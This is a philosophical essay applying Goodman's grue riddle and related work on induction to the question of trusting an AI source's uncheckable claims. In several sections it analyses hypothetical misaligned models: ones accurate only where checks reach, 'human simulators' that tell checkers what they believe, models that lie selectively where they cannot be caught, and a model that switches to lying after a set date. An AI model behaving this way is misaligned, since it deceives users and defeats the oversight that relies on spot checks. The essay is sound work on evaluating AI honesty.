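# Goodman's riddle of induction and the accuracy of AI sources on claims that cannot be checked

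## Goodman's riddle and its version for a source of claims

The new riddle of induction is the problem in the philosophy of science of determining which patterns in past observations give us reason to expect the same in unobserved cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented colour word "grue". An older problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is why past regularities should continue at all. Goodman's problem remains even if we grant that they do. As Roberts puts it in *Again With the Grue!* (2014), observations always contain indefinitely many patterns. These cannot all continue, so a reasoner needs a justified way of choosing among them.

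Anyone who relies on a source of claims faces the same choice, whether the source is a witness, a weather service or a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions). People can check some of the source's claims against the facts but not others. If the source is right every time someone checks, it may be accurate in general, or it may be accurate where people can check and arbitrary elsewhere, since the checks would come out the same in both cases.

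### Marbles and emeralds

Goodman's original example, in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), was a bowl of marbles. Someone draws one marble a day for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day, and every marble is red. Most people would expect the hundredth to be red too. Now let "S" apply to a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S. If a run of red marbles supports predicting that the next will be red, a run of S marbles should support predicting that the next will be S, and therefore not red, but nobody expects that. Goodman called predicates like "red" projectible, meaning that their observed instances support expecting them in unobserved cases, and asked what general rule separates them from predicates like "S".

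The 1955 book used emeralds as the example instead. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, slightly simplified, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green. No stone changes colour at t, so an emerald that stays in the ground until after t is grue only if it has been blue all along. Every emerald that a gemologist records as green before t is also grue. The records therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" alike, although the first predicts that the next emerald dug up after t will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue.

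Goodman aimed this at the philosopher Carl Hempel's attempt in the 1940s to define confirmation by logical form alone. Hooker explains the definition in *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*. Evidence directly confirms a general hypothesis if it logically entails what Hempel called the hypothesis's development, which is what the hypothesis implies for only the individuals that the evidence mentions. For example, the evidence might be that stone *a* is an emerald, that someone examined it before t, and that it is green. For *a*, "all emeralds are green" implies "if *a* is an emerald, it is green", and "all emeralds are grue" implies "if *a* is an emerald, then either someone examined it before t and it is green, or nobody did and it is not green" (Hooker replaces "blue" with "not green" to keep the logic short). The evidence entails both of these statements about *a*.

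Hempel's system also lets evidence for a hypothesis confirm whatever follows from the hypothesis. "All emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds not examined before t are not green, so a single examined green emerald confirms this wrong prediction about all the unexamined ones. Hooker doubts that this is a formal contradiction, since "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" could both be true if no emeralds remained to examine. But a theory of confirmation that supports both predictions doesn't help us predict the colour of the next emerald. Hempel accepted that syntax alone could not define confirmation, and gave his own example of ravens that are "blite", meaning black if examined before t and white otherwise.

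The 1946 paper also gives a case in which the support a record seems to give a prediction depends on how the record is divided. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, the prediction is that the next three will be two balls of another colour and then a red one. On the theories Goodman was criticising, the evidence gives this prediction a low degree of confirmation when described toss by toss, but the highest possible degree when described in blocks of three. Even if the ninety-six colours had come in no order, one could treat the whole run as a single block, and the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses would repeat it exactly would also get the highest degree.

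### Why it does not help that "grue" mentions a time

Most people who encounter "grue" object that its definition refers to a date, while the definition of "green" does not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a careful version of this objection in 1947, arguing that predicates suitable for induction are purely qualitative and that their definitions don't refer to any particular place or time.

However, whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic. Imagine a language in which "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words. Its speakers can define a thing as green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. They can define "blue" the same way with "grue" and "bleen" exchanged. In their language, the definitions of "green" and "blue" are the ones that mention a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages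 mirror each other in all their semantic and syntactical properties, so nothing in the form of the definitions favours either pair. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the ban covers only words that openly mention a time, it doesn't exclude "grue", but if it also covers words that can be analysed into others that mention a time, it excludes every word, including "green".

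Goodman had already shown that the riddle does not need a date. His 1946 paper gives a version of "S" that does not mention time: a marble is S if it is red and is not marble number 100, or if it is not red and is marble number 100. The riddle works with any line between the observed cases and the rest. For a source of claims, the relevant line is between what people can check and what they cannot.

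Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it far more often. Entrenchment is a fact about the history of a practice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applied the riddle to machine learning, points out that this history might be an accident for all anyone knows.

### The version for a source

A *checked claim* is a claim by the source that someone has compared with the facts. A *checkable claim* is one that a given checker could compare with the facts at a given time, whether or not anyone has. Any other claim is *uncheckable* for that checker at that time. The *checked record* is the list of checked claims with the result of each check.

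A source is *accurate throughout* if it is right at the same high rate on checkable and uncheckable claims. It is *accurate only where checkable* if it is right at a high rate on checkable claims and no better than chance on the rest. The second predicate is the counterpart of "grue", and a clean record on checked claims fits both predicates.

Random sampling can support an inference from checked claims to checkable ones. A checker who tests 200 claims picked at random from 10,000 checkable ones can learn a good deal about the other 9,800. But a random sample of checkable claims never includes an uncheckable one. The riddle for sources concerns the inference from checkable claims to uncheckable ones, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

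Repeating Carnap's move, and calling "accurate only where checkable" a rigged predicate because it mentions checking, does not remove the symmetry. Suppose a topic is called reliable or arbitrary according to how the source performs on it. A topic is then "rebitrary" if it is either checkable and reliable or uncheckable and arbitrary, and "arliable" if it is either checkable and arbitrary or uncheckable and reliable. For speakers who begin with these words, a source that is accurate only where checkable is simply rebitrary on every topic. They have to mention checking to describe a source that is accurate throughout, since it is rebitrary where people can check and arliable where they cannot. Any fault in expecting a source to be rebitrary everywhere therefore cannot be identified from the wording of the predicate.

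In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove that, for functions with finitely many inputs and outputs, every possible value at an unobserved input occurs equally often among the functions that agree with the observations. Their illustration uses arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 18, in which 19 counts as 0. Someone observes that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, that it takes every number to itself, fits these observations, but so does the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which takes 0 to 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give any particular value at 0.

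For a source, let each input be a claim and each output be "right" or "wrong". If the source makes n claims and someone has checked m of them, 2^(n−m) patterns of right and wrong remain, and the source is right about any given unchecked claim in exactly half of them. A reasoner who starts by treating all patterns as equally probable will put the chance that the source is right about an unchecked claim at one half, however good its record. This applies to checkable claims that nobody has checked yet as well as to uncheckable ones. Someone who distrusts the source only on uncheckable claims therefore cannot defend that position by starting with equal probabilities, because doing so prevents any learning from experience.

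The point also applies to behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that an AI system's behaviour in observed environments only partly determines its behaviour in new ones, because different internal models of the world can produce the same actions in the old environments and different actions in the new. Observed behaviour can still put bounds on future behaviour, and the paper sets out to derive them. For a source of answers, a record with no known errors puts only very wide bounds on accuracy outside that record unless someone adds an assumption.

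### What 200 checks can and cannot change

A probability calculation shows where the assumption enters. Consider three hypotheses about a source that answers yes/no questions. Under A, it is right 95% of the time on all questions. Under C, it is right 95% of the time on questions that can be checked and 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the rest. Under U, it is right 70% of the time on all questions. Suppose a checker initially gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then checks 200 claims and finds that 190 are right.

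| Hypothesis | Right where checkable | Right elsewhere | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| U | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | practically 0 |

The checker applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability (the prior) by the probability of the observed record under that hypothesis (the likelihood), then rescaling so that the results add up to one. If the checks are independent, the likelihood under A is proportional to 0.95^190 × 0.05^10. Under C it is the same, since all 200 claims were checkable. Under U it is proportional to 0.7^190 × 0.3^10, which is smaller by a factor of about 2.6 × 10^17, so the probability of U is now negligible. The odds of A to C are still 3 to 1, as they were before the first check.

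Before the checks, the accuracy the checker should expect on an uncheckable claim was 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.81. After the checks, it is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.84. The expected accuracy on checkable claims rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

The small rise from 0.81 to 0.84 comes entirely from the removal of U, and it depends on how accurate U is assumed to be. If U is right 90% of the time everywhere instead of 70%, the checker starts with an expected accuracy of 0.85 on uncheckable claims. The same excellent record then lowers that figure to 0.84, because it counts against U, which assigned those claims a fairly high accuracy. Further checks don't help, since the figure is still 0.84 after 200,000 of them at the same rate of success. A checker who wants to end at 0.94 must have thought A about 44 times as probable as C before checking any claims.

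Neth makes the same point about emeralds in *Random Emeralds*. Both generalisations predict the green stones with certainty, so any difference in their probabilities after the evidence must come from a difference before it. The puzzle therefore affects probabilistic theories of confirmation as well as Hempel's logic, as Sprenger also notes. In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober adds that the evidence does raise the probability of "all emeralds are grue", just as C rises from 0.20 to 0.25 in the table. Sober measures confirmation by the size of the increase, and on that measure A gains three times as much as C only because it started three times as high.

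Sober also shows that evidence can confirm a generalisation without confirming its next instance, contrary to what Goodman assumed. Suppose an urn is filled with balls chosen at random from a source that is half red and half green. Each green ball drawn makes it more probable that the whole urn was filled with green balls, because one fewer ball could be red. But the chance that any remaining ball is green stays at one half. Similarly, a record of correct checked claims can make it more probable that a source is right about everything, because fewer claims are left that could be wrong, yet it may not make the unchecked claims any more probable. Whether it does depends on a belief about what connects the checked claims with the unchecked ones. For emeralds, Sober suggests a shared microstructure that determines their colour.

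### Three ways to fail off the record

Being "arbitrary elsewhere" is only one way a source can fail, and the 50% in the example is a figure chosen for illustration. A source with a perfect record on checked claims could fail on uncheckable ones in at least three ways, some more worrying than others.

The source could give *arbitrary answers*, unconnected with the facts. On yes/no questions these are right about half the time. A checker who doesn't know the facts may still be able to detect them, because a source that picks its answer afresh each time will contradict itself on about half of the questions it is asked twice. This test fails if the source picks an answer once and repeats it.

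A source could give answers a checker would believe. The literature calls such a model a human simulator. Its accuracy on uncheckable claims equals the accuracy of the checker's beliefs, which might be 80% on one subject and 30% on another where misconceptions are common. If these figures replace C's 50%, the expected accuracy after the 200 checks becomes 0.91 or 0.79. Strictly, such a source counts as "accurate only where checkable" only on subjects where the checker's beliefs do no better than chance. On other subjects it falls between the two predicates, and it is harder to notice because its answers never surprise the reader.

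The remaining possibility is *deliberate falsehood*. A source that knows the answer 95% of the time and always states the opposite is right 5% of the time, and the expected accuracy falls to 0.73. Rather than lie constantly, a source with something to gain would more plausibly tell the truth about most uncheckable claims and lie about the few that matter, and an average accuracy would not show this.

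The philosopher Marcus Arvan gives a "grue" case of this kind in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A language model's goal might be to tell the truth, or it might be to tell the truth until 1 January 2026 and then lie to achieve its ends. Both goals fit all the data up to that date, and Arvan concludes that no research can find out in time whether a model will misbehave. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. However, his conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. When two hypotheses fit the same behaviour, we can't tell from that behaviour alone which is true. If it followed that no research could tell us, then by the same reasoning nobody could know the colour of an unmined emerald.

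### Where the comparison with emeralds is loose

Goodman's t is one fixed moment, the same for everyone, but the boundary of the checkable differs from person to person. A reader of Finnish can check a translation from Finnish that the person who commissioned it cannot. Every checker therefore has a separate version of C, and a source that fitted one of them would somehow have to follow that checker's abilities. The boundary also changes over time. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the example of an eclipse forecast, which a layperson cannot assess when the astronomer makes it but can confirm on the day by looking up.

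The boundary's movement lets a checker test one version of C. Suppose the checker stores the source's answers to questions that are uncheckable today, and ten of them later become checkable. If C's boundary is fixed at what was checkable when the source answered, about half of those ten answers should be right. If all ten are right, that favours A over this version of C by 1.9^10, or roughly 600 to 1. It doesn't count against a version of C whose boundary encloses everything that anyone will *ever* check, because on that version the ten answers were inside the boundary all along. If the checker had divided C's probability of 0.25 equally between the two versions, the expected accuracy on claims that stay uncheckable rises from 0.84 to 0.89, and no later check can raise it further. Hooker noticed the same ambiguity in "grue", where "not examined before t" can cover stones that someone examines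 afterwards or stones that nobody examines at all.

Another difference is that a stone's colour cannot depend on whether someone is about to look at it, while a source's accuracy may depend on whether its claims can be checked. A witness often knows which parts of a story the police can verify, and the wording of a question can give a language model clues about what the questioner can look up. It would take a strange coincidence between colour and date of discovery for all emeralds to be grue. A source could be accurate only on checkable claims without any such coincidence, as long as it can tell them from uncheckable ones and has some reason, or some trained tendency, to treat the two differently.

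Neth argues that the riddle seems paradoxical because emeralds look like the best case for induction, and offers two less favourable cases. In one, a shady broker presents the stones and also sells bets on the colour of the next. In the other, green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and so tend to lie nearer the surface, where diggers find them earlier. In both cases, it is unsurprising that a run of green stones is weak evidence that later ones will be green. Claims can resemble the second case, because the easy questions may be both the ones people can check and the ones a source gets right, without anyone intending it.

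Finally, nobody thinks that emeralds became green because inspectors threw out the ones that looked wrong. Roberts mentions an exception: an emerald is by definition a green beryl, so the name excludes stones of other colours. But it excludes them whether or not anyone has examined them, which favours "all emeralds are green". Selection among sources depends on examination. People keep the adviser whose checkable advice was good, and developers adjust a language model towards answers that scored well with whoever or whatever did the scoring. Such selection would produce a clean checked record whether A or C is true. Someone who dismisses "all emeralds are grue" as far-fetched therefore cannot dismiss C on the same grounds alone, and the 0.2 that C received in the example needs its own argument, as would a higher or lower figure.

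## Entrenchment and natural kinds as grounds for projecting accuracy

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman answers his riddle with a rule for deciding between hypotheses that the same evidence supports. Applying it to AI sources would mean choosing between "accurate throughout" and "accurate only where checkable" according to how often people have relied on each predicate before.

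### Goodman's rule

In Goodman's terms, people *actually project* a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some of its instances true and before examining the rest. A hypothesis is a candidate for projection only if it has at least one known positive instance, no known negative instance and some instances still to examine. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify, but they conflict over emeralds that nobody examines before t.

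Goodman decides such conflicts by comparing how well entrenched the predicates are. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, points out that entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, so projections of the French "vert" count towards "green". A hypothesis overrides a rival if its subject or predicate is much better entrenched than the rival's and its other term is no less entrenched. Both hypotheses here have the subject "emerald", and "green" is the better entrenched predicate, so the green hypothesis wins. If neither hypothesis is clearly better entrenched, the rule supports neither.

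Goodman's rule covers only hypotheses without exceptions, so consider a language model that has been right on every check. The hypothesis "Every claim by this language model is right" competes with hypotheses that replace "right" with a made-up predicate that agrees with it on checkable claims but differs on others. People have constantly projected "right" but have hardly ever projected the made-up predicates. All these hypotheses share the subject "claim by this language model", so its newness doesn't affect the choice between them. The rule therefore easily favours the hypothesis that the model is right on all its claims, including those that cannot be checked.

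### Bags of marbles

Goodman let a predicate inherit entrenchment from a "parent", a predicate that applies to the class the new one picks out. Otherwise nobody could project a new word, because it has no past use. Someone who has just coined a name for the marbles in bag B can project it because "bagful of marbles" already has a history of use.

The same idea lets evidence about other bags bear on bag B. Suppose someone has emptied several other bags from the same stack and found that each held marbles of a single colour, some all red and others all blue. "Every bag in this stack is uniform in colour" is, in Goodman's term, an *overhypothesis* of "all the marbles in bag B are red". With its support, one red marble from bag B is a strong reason to expect the rest to be red. If the emptied bags had held mixed colours, one red marble would be only weak evidence about the rest.

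Each source corresponds to a bag and each claim to a marble. The useful overhypothesis is that sources of a given sort are as accurate on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones. Evidence for it has to come from other sources, some of whose claims were uncheckable when made but became checkable later. Suppose a checker finds 20 such sources, and 18 of them were as accurate on the later-checked claims as on the rest. If the checker began by treating every rate of success as equally likely, the probability that the next source will also be as accurate on both is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.86. The checker then assigns 0.86 to the hypothesis that a source is accurate throughout and 0.14 to the hypothesis that it is accurate only where checkable. On those probabilities, a source that is right on 95% of checkable claims has an expected accuracy of 0.89 on uncheckable ones. The other sources thus provide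 evidence for setting the odds between the two hypotheses, which 200 checks of the source itself could not change.

However, the checker has to decide which group of sources this one belongs to. If the 20 sources had been of a different sort and only 8 had held up, the expected accuracy would be 0.68. It isn't obvious whether a language model belongs with thermometers, expert witnesses or students who know what is on the exam. Even the right group would provide evidence only about claims that somebody eventually checked.

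### Whether the history of "accurate" carries over

People have long projected accuracy beyond what they could check. Engineers calibrate a space probe's thermometer on Earth and believe its readings from Venus. A jury that finds a witness right about everything the other evidence covers will usually give more weight to what only the witness saw. Patients trust a doctor's diagnosis partly because the doctor has been right about things they could check.

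People had reasons for these habits. The thermometer works by the same physical process on both planets. The witness faces cross-examination and penalties for perjury, and other doctors can check much of what a patient cannot. Goodman's rule depends on how often accuracy has been projected, not on the reasons for projecting it, which is why accuracy carries over to language models so easily. Someone who thinks those reasons justified the projections will want to know whether they also hold for the model.

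A rival predicate, "honest only where someone can check", also has a long history, because employers, teachers and tax inspectors all deal with people who fit it. Tax authorities expect people to declare cash that nobody else records less fully than wages that an employer also reports, and schools supervise exams. For a person under audit, this predicate and "honest" are both well entrenched, so Goodman's rule may not favour either.

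This makes it hard to use the history selectively. If the habit of trusting witnesses carries over to language models, the habit of suspecting unsupervised witnesses should too. People have mostly suspected those who could tell when they were being watched and could gain from behaving differently when they weren't. Whether a language model resembles them depends on facts about the model, which counting past uses of words will not reveal.

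### What a record of habit leaves open

Failed projections also add to a predicate's entrenchment. In the second century, Ptolemy wrote both an astronomical treatise that allowed readers to predict eclipses and a handbook of astrology. For many centuries afterwards, people who could forecast an eclipse also cast horoscopes, often too vague for a client to check, and clients believed both. Those clients projected accuracy from checkable claims to uncheckable ones, and their misplaced trust adds to the entrenchment of "accurate" as much as anyone else's trust does.

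Goodman would not have regarded this as a refutation. Dorst distinguishes describing which inductive inferences people accept from showing why those inferences deserve acceptance, and argues that Goodman was attempting only the first. Goodman held that we justify rules and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other, and that there is no further justification to ask for. He was content to describe the original selection of predicates as "chance choices sanctified by habit". But a checker deciding whether to believe a source needs to know how accurate the source is, and a correct description of the checker's habits doesn't settle that.

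An obvious repair is to count a predicate's successes instead of its uses. Someone in 1900 could have defined a version of "grue" with 1900 as its date, and emeralds dug up in 1901 would have refuted the claim that all emeralds are grue. "Green" has survived many such tests, and all the rivals with past dates have failed. Versions of "accurate only where checkable" with past boundaries can be tested the same way. But extending this result to rivals whose boundaries nobody has yet crossed is another induction.

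Dorst shows that Goodman's riddle also arises for his own rule, which favors hypotheses with better-entrenched predicates. A hypothesis is "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the date is before some chosen day, or if it is unprojectible and the date is after it. Until that day, the record of well-entrenched hypotheses fits "projectible" and "protoprojectible" equally well. Preferring "projectible" because it is better entrenched would assume that the rule will keep working, which is what has to be shown.

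Dorst's more radical objection is that a predicate's history is itself ambiguous. To count past projections of "green", we need to know which class earlier speakers meant, but everything they correctly called green before t was also grue. Dorst compares this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, in which nothing about a person's past calculations seems to fix whether "plus" meant addition or a function that agrees with addition on every sum the person has worked out. The same doubt applies to "accurate", since sources have only been shown to be accurate on claims that somebody could check. Most people will reply that we do know what earlier speakers meant. That is reasonable, but it relies on some classes being more natural meanings than others, which a history of use cannot establish.

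### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine thought that natural selection shaped our choice of predicates. People find green things similar because selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that standards that depend on theory replace this animal sense of similarity as science develops. Both kinds of standard succeed to the extent that they match *natural kinds*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as groupings that do not depend on humans.

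Goodman replied, as Dorst reports, that natural selection could not have favoured "green" over "grue", because the two have been equally useful so far and will differ only after t. This reply is weaker for sources than for emeralds, because a false claim can already have done damage without anyone discovering that it is false. If a trusted elder recommends a plant that slowly harms the liver, those who follow the advice will do worse, even if nobody traces the illness to the plant. Selection could therefore have shaped our trust in other people partly through claims that our ancestors could not check. But it would have done so only for human speakers and for claims with practical consequences.

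The philosopher David Lewis held that the distinction exists in the world itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he thought that for every set of actual and possible things, there is a property of belonging to that set. There are far too many such properties for all of them to matter, so Lewis classed some as natural. The same encyclopedia's *Natural Properties* illustrates the contrast with pairs such as green and grue, or "electrically charged" and "electrically charged and not part of a fish".

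*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* suggests a principle of induction that fits this view. If F is a natural property of the right kind and there is no evidence against projecting it, someone who sees that the observed Fs are G may infer that the unobserved Fs are G, without first showing that F is projectible. For a source, F is "claim made by this source" and G is "right". The principle therefore applies only if the source's claims form a natural class, but a language model's answers about chemistry, contract law and local restaurants may have little in common except that the same program produced them.

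Accuracy itself looks even less like a natural kind. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that white things share nothing except whiteness and whatever goes with it, while samples of phosphorus keep turning out to have more properties in common. Khalidi likewise expects scientific categories to figure in new generalisations and explanations. Right answers about tides and about Tolstoy are like white things, since they share only their accuracy and whatever goes with it. The competences that produce right answers, such as good eyesight or a reliable method of adding, are better candidates for natural kinds. The American philosopher Richard Boyd thought of many kinds as clusters of properties that some underlying mechanism holds together, and a competence fits that description well.

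This supports a narrower inference than "accurate throughout". If a program adds correctly whenever someone checks it, and it uses one procedure for all sums, we have good reason to trust it on sums too long for anyone to check. Its accuracy on sums is much weaker evidence about its answers on ancient history. Suppose half of a source's uncheckable claims come from competences that have been 95% accurate on checkable claims, and the other half come from competences nobody has tested. If we expect 50% accuracy from the untested ones, the expected accuracy on uncheckable claims is about 73%.

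### Suns and diamonds

Which categories are natural may also depend on where one lives. A thought experiment from the literature on controlling AI describes a planet with several small green suns that never set and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is up too. If "grue" means green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up, diamonds are grue, and the inhabitants have an everyday use for the word. They can identify some grue things by testing for hardness, without looking at the colour or the sky. On a planet with a large green sun and small blue ones, "bleen" would be the useful word.

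On Earth, we can usually learn a thing's colour and the time independently of each other. We almost never find out that something is grue without learning both. This is a fact about our surroundings that someone could change, for instance by hiding everything in boxes with detectors that reveal only whether the contents are currently bleen. The two planets have the same physics as ours. What the inhabitants of the first call grue is mostly what we call white, a tendency to reflect both green and blue light.

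On the first planet, one ordinary property of diamonds produces both colours. A single disposition in a source could similarly produce right answers where people can check and unreliable ones elsewhere. A student who has memorised the answers to past papers has a familiar disposition of this kind. This suggests asking whether a source has such a disposition, rather than whether "accurate only where checkable" sounds contrived.

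### Features that people cannot recognise

Quine's defence of our sense of similarity also allows that a different one could work as well or better. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner argues that image-recognition networks may have learned one. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers long assumed that such errors came from accidental quirks of the training data.

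Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against this in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images, whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks still classified new, ordinary images well. When they removed the features that make networks vulnerable to such images from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The features therefore carried information about the categories, even though people could not recognise them. Buckner's "deeper riddle" is whether scientists should project such features, given that neither entrenchment nor evolution gives them a reason to. Human and machine perception do overlap somewhat. Zhou and Firestone, whom Buckner also discusses, found that people could guess the labels networks had given to many nonsense images at rates well above chance.

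If language models also rely on features that people have no words for, a model may be equally accurate across a class of questions that no human predicate describes. This class need not be the set of checkable questions or the set of all questions. An error-free record on checked questions would then give only a rough idea of where the model can be trusted.

Buckner warns that a feature can predict well and still be an artefact, like a lens flare in a photograph, which carries information about the light but is produced by the camera. Test questions can contain artefacts too. In a badly written multiple-choice test, the right option is often the longest, because the test's author took care to make it exactly true. A model that chose the longest option would do well on questions written by people who knew the answers, but this method would not help it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

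### How much naturalness matters

Thorn and Schurz (2024) argue in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* that a property does not have to be natural for us to project it. In one simulation, they formed an arbitrary group by picking members of a population of 10,000 at random, then independently drew a random sample of 100 from the same population. Even in the worst case, where the group made up half the population, its share of the sample differed from its share of the population by just under 4 percentage points on average. Projection worked even though the members had nothing in common except belonging to the group, because drawing the sample did not affect who belonged.

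In a second simulation, Thorn and Schurz generated populations of a million objects clustered around eight prototypes, each object having four measurable qualities. They compared two ways of dividing the objects into eight categories. The more natural way grouped the sampled objects by overall similarity, and the other divided the range of a single quality into equal parts. Across 100,000 populations for each sample size, the similarity-based categories gave more accurate estimates from small samples, but the advantage was slight and faded as the samples grew.

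A checker with thousands of results therefore hardly needs natural kinds to estimate a source's accuracy on other checkable claims. The simulations do not extend to uncheckable claims, because no sample can include them.

Thorn and Schurz also discuss a case that closely resembles a source of answers. A device takes any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. All 1,000 results in a random sample fit some function *f*, but they fit a rival function equally well. On their account, the sample alone does not make agreement with either function projectible. If the device returned 1 for every even number in the sample and 0 for every odd one, most people would expect the pattern to continue. Thorn and Schurz think only background knowledge about which functions such a device is likely to compute warrants this expectation.

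## Independence of accuracy from checking

Statisticians judge an induction by how someone obtained the sample, not by whether its predicates are fit for induction. Interviews at a party conference are a poor guide to how the country will vote, whether or not "voter" is a natural kind. Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers have answered Goodman in a similar way, arguing that we may project any predicate, provided that whether it applies to a thing does not depend on how we came to sample or observe that thing. Looking at an emerald affects whether it is grue but not whether it is green. For a source of claims, the test is whether its accuracy depends on anyone being able to check them.

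### Jackson's condition

T. E. Wilkerson published the first version in a two-page note in 1973. The date in Goodman's definition only separates the emeralds in our sample from the others, so Wilkerson defined a grue thing as one that is either green and in the sample or blue and outside it. Whether an emerald is grue then depends partly on whether it is in the sample, and nobody would infer that the emeralds outside the sample are in it. But Wilkerson did not explain what "depends" means, and bad inductions need not mention a sample. For example, cooking turns lobsters red, so someone who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones, and would be wrong to conclude that lobsters in the sea are red.

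*On Projecting Grue* (Moreland, 1976) treats the choice between predicates as a question about the ways in which a sample is random. Applied to claims, Moreland's test is whether learning that a claim is right changes the probability that it is in the sample. Suppose that half of a source's claims are checkable and that the checker draws a sample from that half. If the source is accurate throughout, a right claim is 50% likely to come from the checkable half, like any other claim. If the source is right about 95% of checkable claims and 50% of the others, the probability is 0.475/0.725, or 66%. The checker may therefore project "right" to claims that cannot be checked only after deciding that accuracy is independent of checkability. Moreland accepted that projection depends on the situation, and discussed cases in which "grue" is the predicate to project.

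In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a condition on induction that uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Freitag's *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox* restates and criticises it. Suppose that every K we have observed has been both F and G. If we know that those Ks would not have been G without being F, then our observations do not support expecting Ks that are not F to be G. Cooked lobsters, for example, would not have been red without being cooked, so their colour is no evidence about the colour of live ones. An examined emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. The condition therefore blocks the projection of "grue" to unexamined emeralds and allows that of "green".

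Someone who projects "grue" could assert the opposite counterfactual, that an examined green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, answers two forms of this objection. Adina Roskies asked how we know that the emerald would have stayed green. Warren replies that our general theory of nature implies it, and that we may rely on that theory when we judge a newly invented predicate. Dorst's objection is more radical. We judge what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours. A grue-speaker, who thinks that grue things look alike, may count a world where the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar to ours than one where it is green. Warren answers that such a person no longer means what we mean by "would". Anyone who based predictions on this notion of similarity would also expect blue emeralds after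 the date in the definition and keep finding green ones.

Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, thinks that Jackson applied the condition correctly but never explained why it should matter. On Schramm's account, the counterfactual is part of the evidence. Anyone who accepts that a stone is green, as a fact about the stone, also accepts that it would be green if nobody had looked. A person who accepts the green evidence in this sense cannot also accept the grue evidence, so at most one of the two hypotheses gets any confirmation. But this does not settle which evidence to accept. In Schramm's example, a paint factory contaminates a batch of green paint, which will now turn blue after ten years, and sells it as "guaranteed grue". Schramm's neighbour buys a canister on the black market and believes the label, while Schramm thinks it is ordinary green paint. They agree about the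 logic and the meaning of every word, and disagree only about what is in the canister.

### Emeroses and crows

Goodman also invented the "emerose", which is either an emerald that someone has observed or a rose that nobody has. All the emeroses observed so far are green, and each would have been green even if nobody had observed it. Jackson's condition therefore lets us conclude that unobserved roses are green. But an emerald that nobody had observed would not have been an emerose. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition to require reason to believe that the sampled things would still have been both K (here, emeroses) and G (green) if nobody had observed them.

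Peter Godfrey-Smith found a way around the revision. He let the word "emerose" cover all emeralds, observed or not, together with the unobserved roses. An observed emerald would then have been both an emerose and green even if nobody had observed it, but it still gives us no evidence about roses. The same problem can arise with a source. Suppose a program answers checkable questions in arithmetic and uncheckable ones about the distant future. Its sums would have been right even if nobody had been able to check them, but that gives us no reason to believe its forecasts. Jackson's counterfactual can hold for every checked claim even though the uncheckable claims differ in some other way.

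Godfrey-Smith's own condition rules out an induction if there is a confounder, a property that explains why the sampled things are G and that some of the unsampled things lack. For emeroses, the confounder is being an emerald. But the condition seems to exclude too much. The crows we see are black because of melanin, which albino crows lack, so on this condition we could not infer that all crows are black even after seeing thousands of black ones. We would be wrong about the albinos, but a good induction can lead to a false conclusion.

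In 2023 Warren combined several requirements for induction from sampled Ks to unsampled ones. The methods of sampling and observing must not change which things are K or which Ks are G. The same sampling method must be able to reach every K in some possible situation that differs from the actual one only as much as the different use of the method requires. For example, a gemologist whose method works only in North America cannot reach emeralds elsewhere, and so cannot draw conclusions about them by this kind of induction alone. The sample must also be large enough, and the reasoner must have no other evidence that unsampled Ks differ from sampled ones. Finally, the premises must not rest on an induction that fails.

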